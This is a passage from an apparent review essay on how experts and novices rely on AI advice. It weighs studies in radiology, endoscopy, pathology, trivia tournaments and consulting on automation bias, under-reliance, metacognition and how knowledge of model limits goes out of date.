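Some recent language-model studies also focus on average benefit. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) tested a system that recommends treatment for strokes. It raised non-specialists' correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85%, while specialists, who had less room to improve, showed no significant gain. These averages don't show which group the system misled more. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) comes closer to showing this. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased responses from the model markedly reduced that help,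 so the less experienced physicians had more to lose when the model was wrong.

### Weighing the evidence

The review by Jackson and colleagues puts these studies in context, with separate results for performance, actions and attitudes. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, including Yu and colleagues' experiment. It helped non-experts more in six studies and experts more in two. In four of the 11 studies that measured actions, experts agreed with the AI less often, or moved towards its advice less, than non-experts did. The other seven found no clear relationship. Experts usually had a lower opinion of AI.

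These counts don't separate wrong advice from right, so they don't directly show whether experience protects people. Only two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed reported that experts followed incorrect advice less often than non-experts. The review also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which excluded 222 papers at the last stage of screening. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, with 27 radiologists, was too small to qualify.

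In the smaller studies, more experienced groups did better, or changed their answers less, when the AI was wrong. Experiments by Dratsch, Rainey, Kim, Dusunceli Atman and Leroy and their colleagues found this, as did one led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes. In Pesapane's experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the least experienced readers followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations and the most experienced followed 30.0%. With two readers in each group, these percentages represent 25 and 18 readings.

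Experience probably protects people from wrong AI advice, at least in reading scans, but nobody can yet say by how much. The estimates range from no measurable harm among experienced readers to a 37-point drop. The most experienced group in each of these experiments had at most 11 people, except for Rainey and colleagues' 40 radiographers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

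### How experience might help

One explanation is that experts form their own opinion first and can compare the AI's with it. Pesapane's experiment tested part of this by showing the AI's recommendation either before or after the radiologist's own reading. Readers followed a wrong recommendation 36.1% of the time when it came first, and gave up a correct first reading for it in 33.9% of cases when it came second. The two rates measure slightly different things, but they give little sign that making a first judgement is enough. The most experienced readers still did better than the least experienced when the AI came second (28.3% against 38.3%), so the quality of the first judgement, or the reader's confidence in it, may matter more than having made one.

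Experts may also notice features that don't fit the AI's answer. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in each risk estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating fell from 5 for accurate estimates to 1 for misleading ones, while the early-stage residents' fell only from 4 to 3. These ratings are more direct evidence that the advanced residents recognized misleading estimates than a low rate of agreement would be.

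Confidence could protect experts even when they haven't recognised an error. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. It would be reasonable for anyone who believed both ratings to defer to the AI. A more confident radiologist will defer less, perhaps even when the AI is right.

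AI can also raise novices' confidence without leading them to re-examine the evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) records the reasons radiology residents gave for revising a reading after seeing AI output. Some said they changed the category because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, but the main reason they gave for changing only their confidence was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

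Recognising an error doesn't always lead people to act on it. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that when the AI's estimates were misleading, residents who had identified the correct BI-RADS category still followed its wrong course of action 19.4% of the time. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted it. General knowledge of AI may not be enough either, since Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong model advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

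### Why the results differ

The studies define experience differently. Yu and colleagues divided radiologists at six years of practice, so their less experienced group had already qualified. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared early trainees with later ones who had all completed a placement in breast imaging. Leroy and colleagues asked whether people had completed their medical training, which is a weak measure of how much they knew about autism. A specialist placement may protect someone from errors in that specialty better than many years of general practice, and counting only years of experience would not show this.

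How hard the error is to spot also matters. Pesapane's team moved the AI's recommendation by one category to keep it plausible, and even the most experienced radiologists followed it in almost a third of cases. The fourth- and fifth-year residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study faced much larger errors and resisted nearly all of them. Experience can help people catch a mistake only if the case contains some sign of it that they have learned to recognise.

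False alarms and missed findings may also affect experts differently, because an alarm gives the reader a specific place to inspect and a miss does not. In July 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published an experiment in which 10 mammography readers worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers that the tool missed, but only 39% when they used the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases when using it. False alarms did not worsen performance in the same way, as readers correctly cleared 39% of the falsely flagged mammograms with the tool, compared with 21% without it.

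In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the software's false alarms did not measurably sway the very experienced radiologists. The experiment did not test how they would respond to missed findings, which is the harder test, because the researchers had chosen scans on which the software's only errors were false alarms. Many of those reading the scans assumed that a commercial product would miss very little.

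## When the AI is right: whether experts reject good advice

Many researchers believe that experts tend to reject an AI's advice even when it is right. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument that people who feel competent give their own judgement more weight, so they turn down advice that contradicts it even when the advice is better. They add that weighing each recommendation against one's own view takes effort, which builds up over repeated use. In their experiment on personal-finance decisions, participants who rated their own expertise highly accepted less of the AI's advice as the session went on, although all of it was sound. A high self-rating does not show that a participant knew much about finance.

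### National-security professionals and algorithmic advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) is an early and much-cited source for the argument. Most of its experiments showed that lay people favour advice from algorithms. When participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards a number they believed came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way towards the same number when they believed it came from other people.

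Another experiment compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed a man's weight and estimated the probability of three events, including the United Kingdom formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. The professionals gave the advice much less weight than lay people did, whether it supposedly came from an algorithm or from people. Logg and colleagues note that lawyers estimating verdicts similarly gave less weight to advice than law students did. So the professionals may have been discounting advice in general rather than algorithms in particular.

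When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the lay people's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate, but they tested only three events, and the advice was much better on some than on others. They measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 and gives a forecast of 50% a score of 0.5 whatever happens. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Brexit and 1.55 on the sanctions, which came two days before the end of the year. Its average was 0.68, so adopting it in full would have produced worse forecasts overall than answering 50% every time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the professionals should have taken more advice, although it is good evidence that they took little.

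### Endoscopists with an AI more accurate than they were

A medical study gives a clearer test, because its AI was plainly better than the people using it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 endoscopists to judge whether videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, showed cancer or its precursors. The main result was that in 16% of cases examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended with the wrong diagnosis.

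The study's counts of decisions, made first without the AI and then with it, allow a comparison of experts and non-experts:

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions | 752 | 282 |
| Correct without AI | 68% | 71% |
| AI correct | 85% | 85% |
| Correct with AI | 75% | 74% |
| Wrong in the end although the AI was correct | 119 (16%) | 46 (16%) |
| Wrong at first, then corrected when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
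| Right at first, then misled when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The 16% figure is the same for both groups. Experts accepted fewer of the AI's valid corrections, but with only 57 opportunities the gap could easily be due to chance. A more worrying result is that the experts changed their answers equally often for right and wrong advice. If their scepticism had been informed, they would have changed their answers more often when the AI was right.

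Roser and colleagues report one significant difference between experts and non-experts (p = 0.042). When the AI was correct, experts were more likely to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The researchers interpret this as a sign that experts are averse to algorithms, but the result is based on only five decisions by experts and six by non-experts, and aversion explains it poorly. An examiner who clung to a first judgement would have kept the correct diagnosis, and so would one who trusted the AI. The examiners may have wavered when they watched the same video a second time, which would explain the result equally well. The division into groups is also a little uncertain, since the four experts were 18% of the examiners but made 27% of the decisions.

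Roser and colleagues suggest that blindly following the AI would have produced about 16% more correct diagnoses. That figure leaves out the 55 decisions in which the examiner ended up right and the AI was wrong. Subtracting them gives a gain of about 11 percentage points, still far more than the examiners gained by deciding for themselves when to follow the AI. In interviews, examiners often could not explain why they had overruled the AI, except to say that it "did not feel right".

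### The trivia tournament

Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players, in nine teams, who competed alongside 16 AI agents over 24 games. Players could reject an AI by refusing to let it act, or by seeing its answer and not using it.

In the opening phase of each round, any player or AI teammate could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One team asked to mute an AI immediately after it interrupted with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ. Across 387 such questions, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and these teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Most muting (73%) came too late, while 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of 20. The one team that lost points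 by muting was a strong team that muted its AIs too readily.

In the other phase, which produced 1,440 decisions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more often than if each team had always picked the better of its two AIs (77.6%). The skilled players therefore used most of the help available to them.

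Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to take a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities (under-reliance) and dropped their own correct answer in 1.7% (over-reliance). They conclude that the players tended to be too cautious, but the two rates are hard to compare. In 820 of the 998 opportunities for under-reliance, the team was unsure or had no answer, so it had little to give up. When teams were confident in a wrong answer, they failed to take a correct one 16.9% of the time. In most of the 666 opportunities for over-reliance, at least one AI backed the team's correct answer. When neither AI backed it, teams dropped their answer 12.9% of the time. The tournament also had no novices, so it cannot show that experts reject more good advice than other people.

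### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when the team's first answer was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer, and the other AI had the right one. This happened only 31 times, but the 20 cases in which the team failed to switch make up about half of all the under-reliance in the tournament. Confident teams stayed wrong in 17 of 21 cases, and unsure teams in 3 of 10. When no AI backed the wrong answer, teams missed the correct one only 2% of the time.

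"Under-reliance" is an odd name for this, because the teams were siding with an AI, just the wrong one. Siding with it was usually sensible, too. Gor and colleagues' counts imply at least 183 cases in which one AI confirmed a correct answer and the other disputed it. A team that always kept its answer when the AIs split this way would have been right in at least 183 of 214 cases where somebody had the correct answer. (The counts need some caution, since the opportunities add up to 1,664, more than the number of decisions.)

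Gor and colleagues report that highly skilled players were better calibrated overall, with a gap of 8% against 22% for less skilled players. They also claim that high-skill teams were especially susceptible to the confirmation effect because expertise made them overconfident. Both could be true, since people may judge their own knowledge well in general and still be too reluctant to give up an answer when something seems to confirm it. But they give no figures for the second claim, and 31 cases across nine teams leave only three or four per team. The teams also show no simple pattern by skill. Middling teams balanced under-reliance and over-reliance best, while one strong team under-relied and one weak team over-relied. The numbers do support the finding that confident teams were harder to correct.

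Pathologists show a similar pattern. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. When the AI's estimate was more than 15 percentage points away from a wrong first estimate, its weight was 0.43 and the expert's was 0.47. When the AI's estimate was closer and wrong in the same direction, its weight rose to 0.60 and the expert's fell to 0.25.

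The comparison is not quite even, because Rosbach and colleagues kept the nearby cases only if the final estimate was also wrong in that direction, and did not filter the distant ones this way. They also describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

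Novices, like experts, seem to have a weakness for advice that agrees with them. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 lay people to choose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms, then played them a spoken AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted their choice. Participants' confidence rose when the AI agreed with them and barely changed when it disagreed. They still changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them, compared with 1.2% where it agreed. The recommendations were scripted and no answer counted as correct, so the experiment measures the AI's influence on participants, not their errors.

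### Evidence that experience reduces harmful rejection

A larger medical study provides the strongest evidence against the idea that experts reject good advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students to classify 21 photographs of eardrums as showing acute infection, fluid without acute infection, or a normal eardrum. The participants then saw the same images in a new order, with probabilities they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up these probabilities so that the "AI" was right on 18 images and wrong on three.

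They calculated two ratios, and lower is better for both. Harmful rejection is the number of wrong final answers divided by the number of right ones, in cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Automation bias is the same ratio for cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

| Clinical experience | People | Accuracy when AI right, before → after | Accuracy when AI wrong, before → after | Harmful rejection | Automation bias |
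|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical students | 73 | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% | 0.68 | 0.9 |

Both errors, rejecting valid corrections and following wrong advice, became less common with experience. When the results are converted into shares, the most experienced doctors accepted about 60% of valid corrections and gave up about 47% of their correct answers after wrong advice. For students the figures were about 48% and 58%, so they were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong than when it was right. If stubbornness were the experts' main problem, rejection of valid corrections should have risen with experience.

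The result has limits. Participants received wrong advice on only three images, which all the groups had already found hard. Hedman and colleagues write that this advice did not mislead the most experienced doctors, but those doctors' accuracy on the three images fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students' did. The study's figures are also inconsistent. Participants were right after correct advice 78% of the time according to its counts of decisions, but 83% according to its accuracy results. The ratios may therefore overstate how often people rejected good advice, though this would not obviously explain the trend across groups. Years of clinical work are also a rough guide to how many eardrums someone has examined.

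*Do as AI say* (2021) found that physicians had no aversion to advice labelled as coming from an AI. They tended to agree with advice whatever its source, and those with less expertise in the task did so more. In a related experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their final diagnosis, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. The label made almost no difference for other physicians. Most studies of attitudes find that experts think less of AI than non-experts do, but this evidently does not always lead them to reject its advice.

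### When low trust is correct

Rejecting advice looked harmful in these medical studies partly because the AI was more accurate than the doctors. In the endoscopy study, the AI was right 85% of the time and experts alone 71%. In the ear study, the AI was right 86% of the time, while the most experienced doctors were right 69% of the time alone and 80% with its help. But an expert who is more accurate than the AI, and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, should ignore it, as the earlier worked example showed.

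This means that justified scepticism can become a mistake as the AI improves. The expert in that example was right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, so the expert was right in 59% of their disagreements. If the AI improves to 95% and the expert stays the same, the expert will be right in only 23% of them. Someone who had rightly learned to overrule the old system would now be wrong to do so about three times in four. Diagnosis from eardrum images may already be close to this point. Hedman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which clinicians diagnosed 65% of such images correctly and an algorithm 96%. The trivia agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, so players who muted current systems as often would probably be muting them far too much.

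People can be right to override an AI that performs better than they do. The trivia teams started well below their AIs and finished above them, because they could often tell which answer fitted the clues. The endoscopists could not reliably tell which answer was right, and finished about 11 points below theirs.

For some decisions, nobody can say whether the expert or the AI was right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, notes that such choices involve weighing criteria that have no common scale, and that they have no single correct answer. An admissions officer who sets aside an algorithm's rating of an applicant may be stubborn, or may value something the algorithm was not built to predict. Counting the officer's decision as under-reliance assumes that the algorithm was built to predict the right thing.

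## Knowing where AI systems fail

Error recognition means seeing that a particular answer is wrong, which the trivia players could often do and the endoscopists could not. Awareness of model limits means knowing which kinds of task and case a system tends to get wrong. General awareness means knowing that AI systems make mistakes. People can have one of these without the others. For example, a patient who has read that chatbots invent facts may not know whether they are good at spotting drug interactions, while a pharmacist who has never used a chatbot may see immediately that it has suggested ten times the normal dose.

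General awareness that AI makes mistakes seems common among both experts and novices, though the evidence is indirect. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* and the experts in most studies of clinicians' attitudes had doubts about AI, but neither source measured how common this awareness is in each group. General awareness does not prevent heavy reliance, since those students relied heavily on AI despite their doubts. It also doesn't help people decide which answers to check, because it gives them equal reason to doubt every answer.

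### Recognising a wrong answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can spot a language model's errors from its explanations. The 301 participants, recruited online, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some of the questions were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others were trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

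The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see. They calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect recognition scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but participants' estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. Internal confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that participants could not get from the explanations.

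Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and on the multiple-choice set GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and PaLM 2 50%. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overestimated their accuracy on this set. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were poor at recognizing errors, which is separate from how much they trusted the models overall.

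A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at recognising errors, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest. Anyone can judge an explanation by its length, and a novice who can't judge its content may have few other cues.

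For each multiple-choice topic, Steyvers and colleagues also compared participants who expected to get more than half of the questions right with those who expected to get fewer. With GPT-3.5, the more confident group scored 0.600 for error recognition and the less confident group 0.579, a difference too small to count as evidence of an advantage. In both groups, participants' estimates differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. The results for PaLM 2 were similar.

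This is a weak test of domain expertise, because participants rated their own knowledge and someone who expects to answer 55% of high-school physics questions correctly is not an expert in physics. Still, the comparison suggests that feeling knowledgeable about a topic does little to help people spot a model's errors in it.

Actual knowledge matters more once someone suspects an error. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at trials in which the wording of the explanation happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these trials, participants were better at recognising doubtful answers but no better at answering correctly themselves.

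People who don't know where an AI system fails may accept its answer when they would otherwise admit they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers at French and Italian universities. When participants were given wrong AI advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying participants for correct answers barely helped.

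### Missing the usual signs of doubt

People judge someone else's answer by signs such as hesitation as well as by the answer itself. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested how people do this with machines. Participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated from 0 to 100 how confident the agent seemed. The agent was supposedly a person or a robot, but the same rules generated the choices and response times of both.

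Participants thought the agent was more confident when it answered quickly, when it was right and when the pattern was easier to see. They also rated the robot as more confident than the person (an average of 54 against 46), although the two behaved identically. The gap was similar (57 against 48) when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It shrank to four points when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population, and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

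These ratings measure how confident a machine seems, not how accurate people think it is. But in another experiment, participants were more willing to change their answer after advice from the algorithm than after equally good advice from a person. Without signs of doubt to go on, they seem to have relied on a belief that machines are good at this sort of task. None of the experiments compared experts with novices. An expert could in principle rely less on such beliefs by examining the content of an answer, but that was hardly possible in these tasks because the agent gave no reasons.

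### Judging which tasks an AI can do

Professionals can also misjudge which parts of their own work an AI does well. In a 2023 experiment described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. The title refers to the uneven boundary between tasks the model could do and tasks that seemed about as difficult but that it could not do.

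Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that, on a product-innovation exercise within GPT-4's capabilities, consultants using the model completed 12% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case beyond its capabilities, consultants got the right answer 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4 alone, and 60% with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts.

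The consultants were experienced, and the tasks resembled their daily work. Most had enough domain expertise to solve the strategy case alone, but they could not reliably tell that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The trained group's result suggests that skill with prompts should not be treated as knowledge of a model's limits. The overview may have helped the consultants get more polished answers, or made them readier to use what they got, but the scores alone cannot show which. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people with more technical knowledge of AI assessed themselves less accurately, so such knowledge is not a sure remedy either.

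The strategy case was deliberately chosen so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so it can't show how often consultants would meet such a task at work. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote on his blog One Useful Thing that the team had trouble finding a task on which skilled people would consistently beat GPT-4. They chose one that exploited the model's blind spots, so that its answer would be wrong but convincing. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about what AI can do. It is still useful evidence about people, because the consultants had no obvious sign that the task was beyond what GPT-4 could do reliably.

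Expertise may even point people to the wrong tasks, because experts know what is hard for people in their field and may expect the same things to be hard for an AI. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on abstract reasoning puzzles, cites findings that the puzzles that are difficult for people are not the ones that are difficult for AI systems. Similarly, in Rainey and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the examinations that the AI got wrong were the easier ones for people. A radiographer who checked the AI only on X-rays that looked difficult would have missed many of its errors.

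### Whether practice teaches the limits

People might instead learn an AI's limits by using it and seeing the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians, averaging 13 and 11 years of professional experience. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

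The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that worked equally for all | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
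| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' choices made the labels harder to test. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. The labels would seem right, but the gap would exist only because the physicians gave an effective drug to fewer patients in the second group. A physician would also leave only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug.

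This can't fully explain the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. The average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. That was good evidence that the drug was unnecessary, yet physicians still rated it near the middle of the scale. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to think it worked better. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people notice recovery after treatment and give too little weight to recovery without it, although their correlations don't prove this.

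Physicians in the first experiment also reported their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither significantly predicted how much the labels affected their treatment decisions, so physicians who distrusted AI in general evidently still needed to compare the patients' outcomes.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, but the new study had no lay group, so it does not show whether physicians learn faster or slower than other people. Because the disease was invented, the physicians also could not use their medical knowledge, which is how an expert would normally catch a bad label. They had no other information at first and no warning that the AI was untested, so it was reasonable to start by following it. It is more worrying that their beliefs about the drug were still wrong after 60 patients. The experiments suggest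 that a medical career does not by itself give people the habit of testing an AI's labels against results.

Practice probably teaches more when each error is visible. The trivia players saw their AIs give wrong answers to questions they understood, and most teams muted the AIs, which helped. The physicians could not tell from any single patient that a label was wrong, because even a highly sensitive patient may fail to recover. They had to compare recovery rates across several groups, which required leaving some patients untreated. Much professional use of AI is more like the physicians' situation. For example, a bank that follows an AI's advice to refuse a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

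### Why knowledge of limits goes out of date

Accurate knowledge of an AI's limits can quickly become outdated. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By summer, The Decoder reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official setup. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

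The people at ARC Prize, who run the benchmark and study AI's limits for a living, had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. But on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

Some of the early failures came from the setup rather than the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the software kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised older material. ARC Prize's official setup had discarded that reasoning after every action. ARC Prize defended its setup as a fair way to compare models from different companies. For users, a failure may disappear when a product's settings change, even if the model's name stays the same.

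Outdated knowledge of where an AI fails can lead people to doubt the wrong outputs. Suppose someone asks an AI 100 legal questions and 100 arithmetic questions. The old model gets 5 legal answers and 60 arithmetic answers wrong, so the user checks only the arithmetic and catches 60 of the 65 errors. A new model still gets 5 legal answers wrong but only 3 arithmetic answers. If the user keeps checking only the arithmetic, they catch 3 of the 8 errors, and 97 of their 100 checks confirm a correct answer. Five errors still get through, as before, but the user would now catch more by checking the legal answers instead. Someone who rejects the arithmetic answers without checking them does much worse, because they discard 97 correct answers to avoid 3 wrong ones.

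Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment shows how an old impression can persist. Participants first watched two algorithms do the image task, with feedback after each choice. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate without telling participants, who still judged the previously better algorithm to be more confident, by 59 to 55, and rated it as more competent at the end. The competence rating was not necessarily a mistake, since that algorithm had been right more often over the whole experiment. Participants also got no feedback in the second phase, which made the change hard to notice. Users who don't check a model's answers are in much the same position when a company updates it.

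It is not yet known whether experts or novices revise their views of AI faster. Colombatto and Fleming did not compare people by expertise, and Vinas and colleagues tested only physicians, with labels that never improved. Either group could plausibly be faster. Experts can recognize when an AI's answers in their field have improved, but those who gave up on it after a bad experience may no longer be looking. Novices may have fewer fixed opinions to abandon, but they are less able to tell whether a new model's answer is correct or just more convincing. A fair test would give both groups the same AI, change which tasks it gets wrong partway through, and count how many cases each group needs before it starts doubting the AI on the tasks it now gets wrong.

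## Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI

A person who knows how often an AI is right still has to judge whether their own answer is more likely to be right. Reliance therefore depends on metacognition as well as trust in the AI. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) analyses poor reliance by comparing the person's confidence and the AI's confidence with the correctness of their respective answers.

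### Comparing two estimates

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, an AI does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds of the AI being right rather than the person are:

q(1 − p) : p(1 − q)

These odds favour the AI whenever q is greater than p, so the person should go with whichever of the two is more likely to be right on that question. But people have to estimate p and q, and either estimate can be wrong.

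Imagine that a tax adviser decides whether business expenses are deductible in 100 unusual cases, and a newcomer to tax does the same in 100 routine ones. The AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds, and both people know this.

| | Adviser, unusual cases | Newcomer, routine cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right when working alone | 70% | 90% |
| Believes they are right | 90% | 60% |
| Believes the AI is right | 80% | 80% |
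| Choice when they disagree | Keeps own answer | Follows the AI |
| Final score | 70 | 80 |
| Score with the opposite choice | 80 | 90 |

The adviser and the newcomer both have a correct view of the AI, yet each loses 10 points. A trust questionnaire would not reveal a problem with either of them, and telling them the AI's accuracy would change nothing. The adviser needs to learn how often their own judgments are wrong in unusual cases, and the newcomer needs to learn how reliable their own judgments already are in routine ones.

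A wrong self-estimate does harm only if it leads someone to misjudge whether they or the AI is more accurate. If the newcomer were right 70% of the time but believed it was 40%, following the AI would still be the better choice. Underconfidence therefore does novices little harm on tasks where the AI is better than they are. Overconfidence does experts more harm as AI systems overtake them.

People can do better still if they know which of their own answers to doubt. Suppose the adviser gets 90% of one type of case right and half of another, the 100 cases are split evenly between the two types, and the AI is right 80% of the time on both. An adviser who can tell the types apart and follows the AI only on the second will get 85 cases right, more than either would alone. Psychologists use "metacognitive sensitivity" for this ability to feel more confident when right than when wrong, and "metacognitive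 accuracy" for how closely a person's estimate of their overall performance matches their actual performance.

Novices and experts seem to differ in whom they trust more. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment rated the AI far above themselves. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) found that less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones did the reverse. Either group could be right, and only a comparison with actual performance can show whether their confidence is misplaced.

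### What workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had used it for. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their own ability to do it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also said whether they had thought critically, and whether using AI had made such thinking easier or harder.

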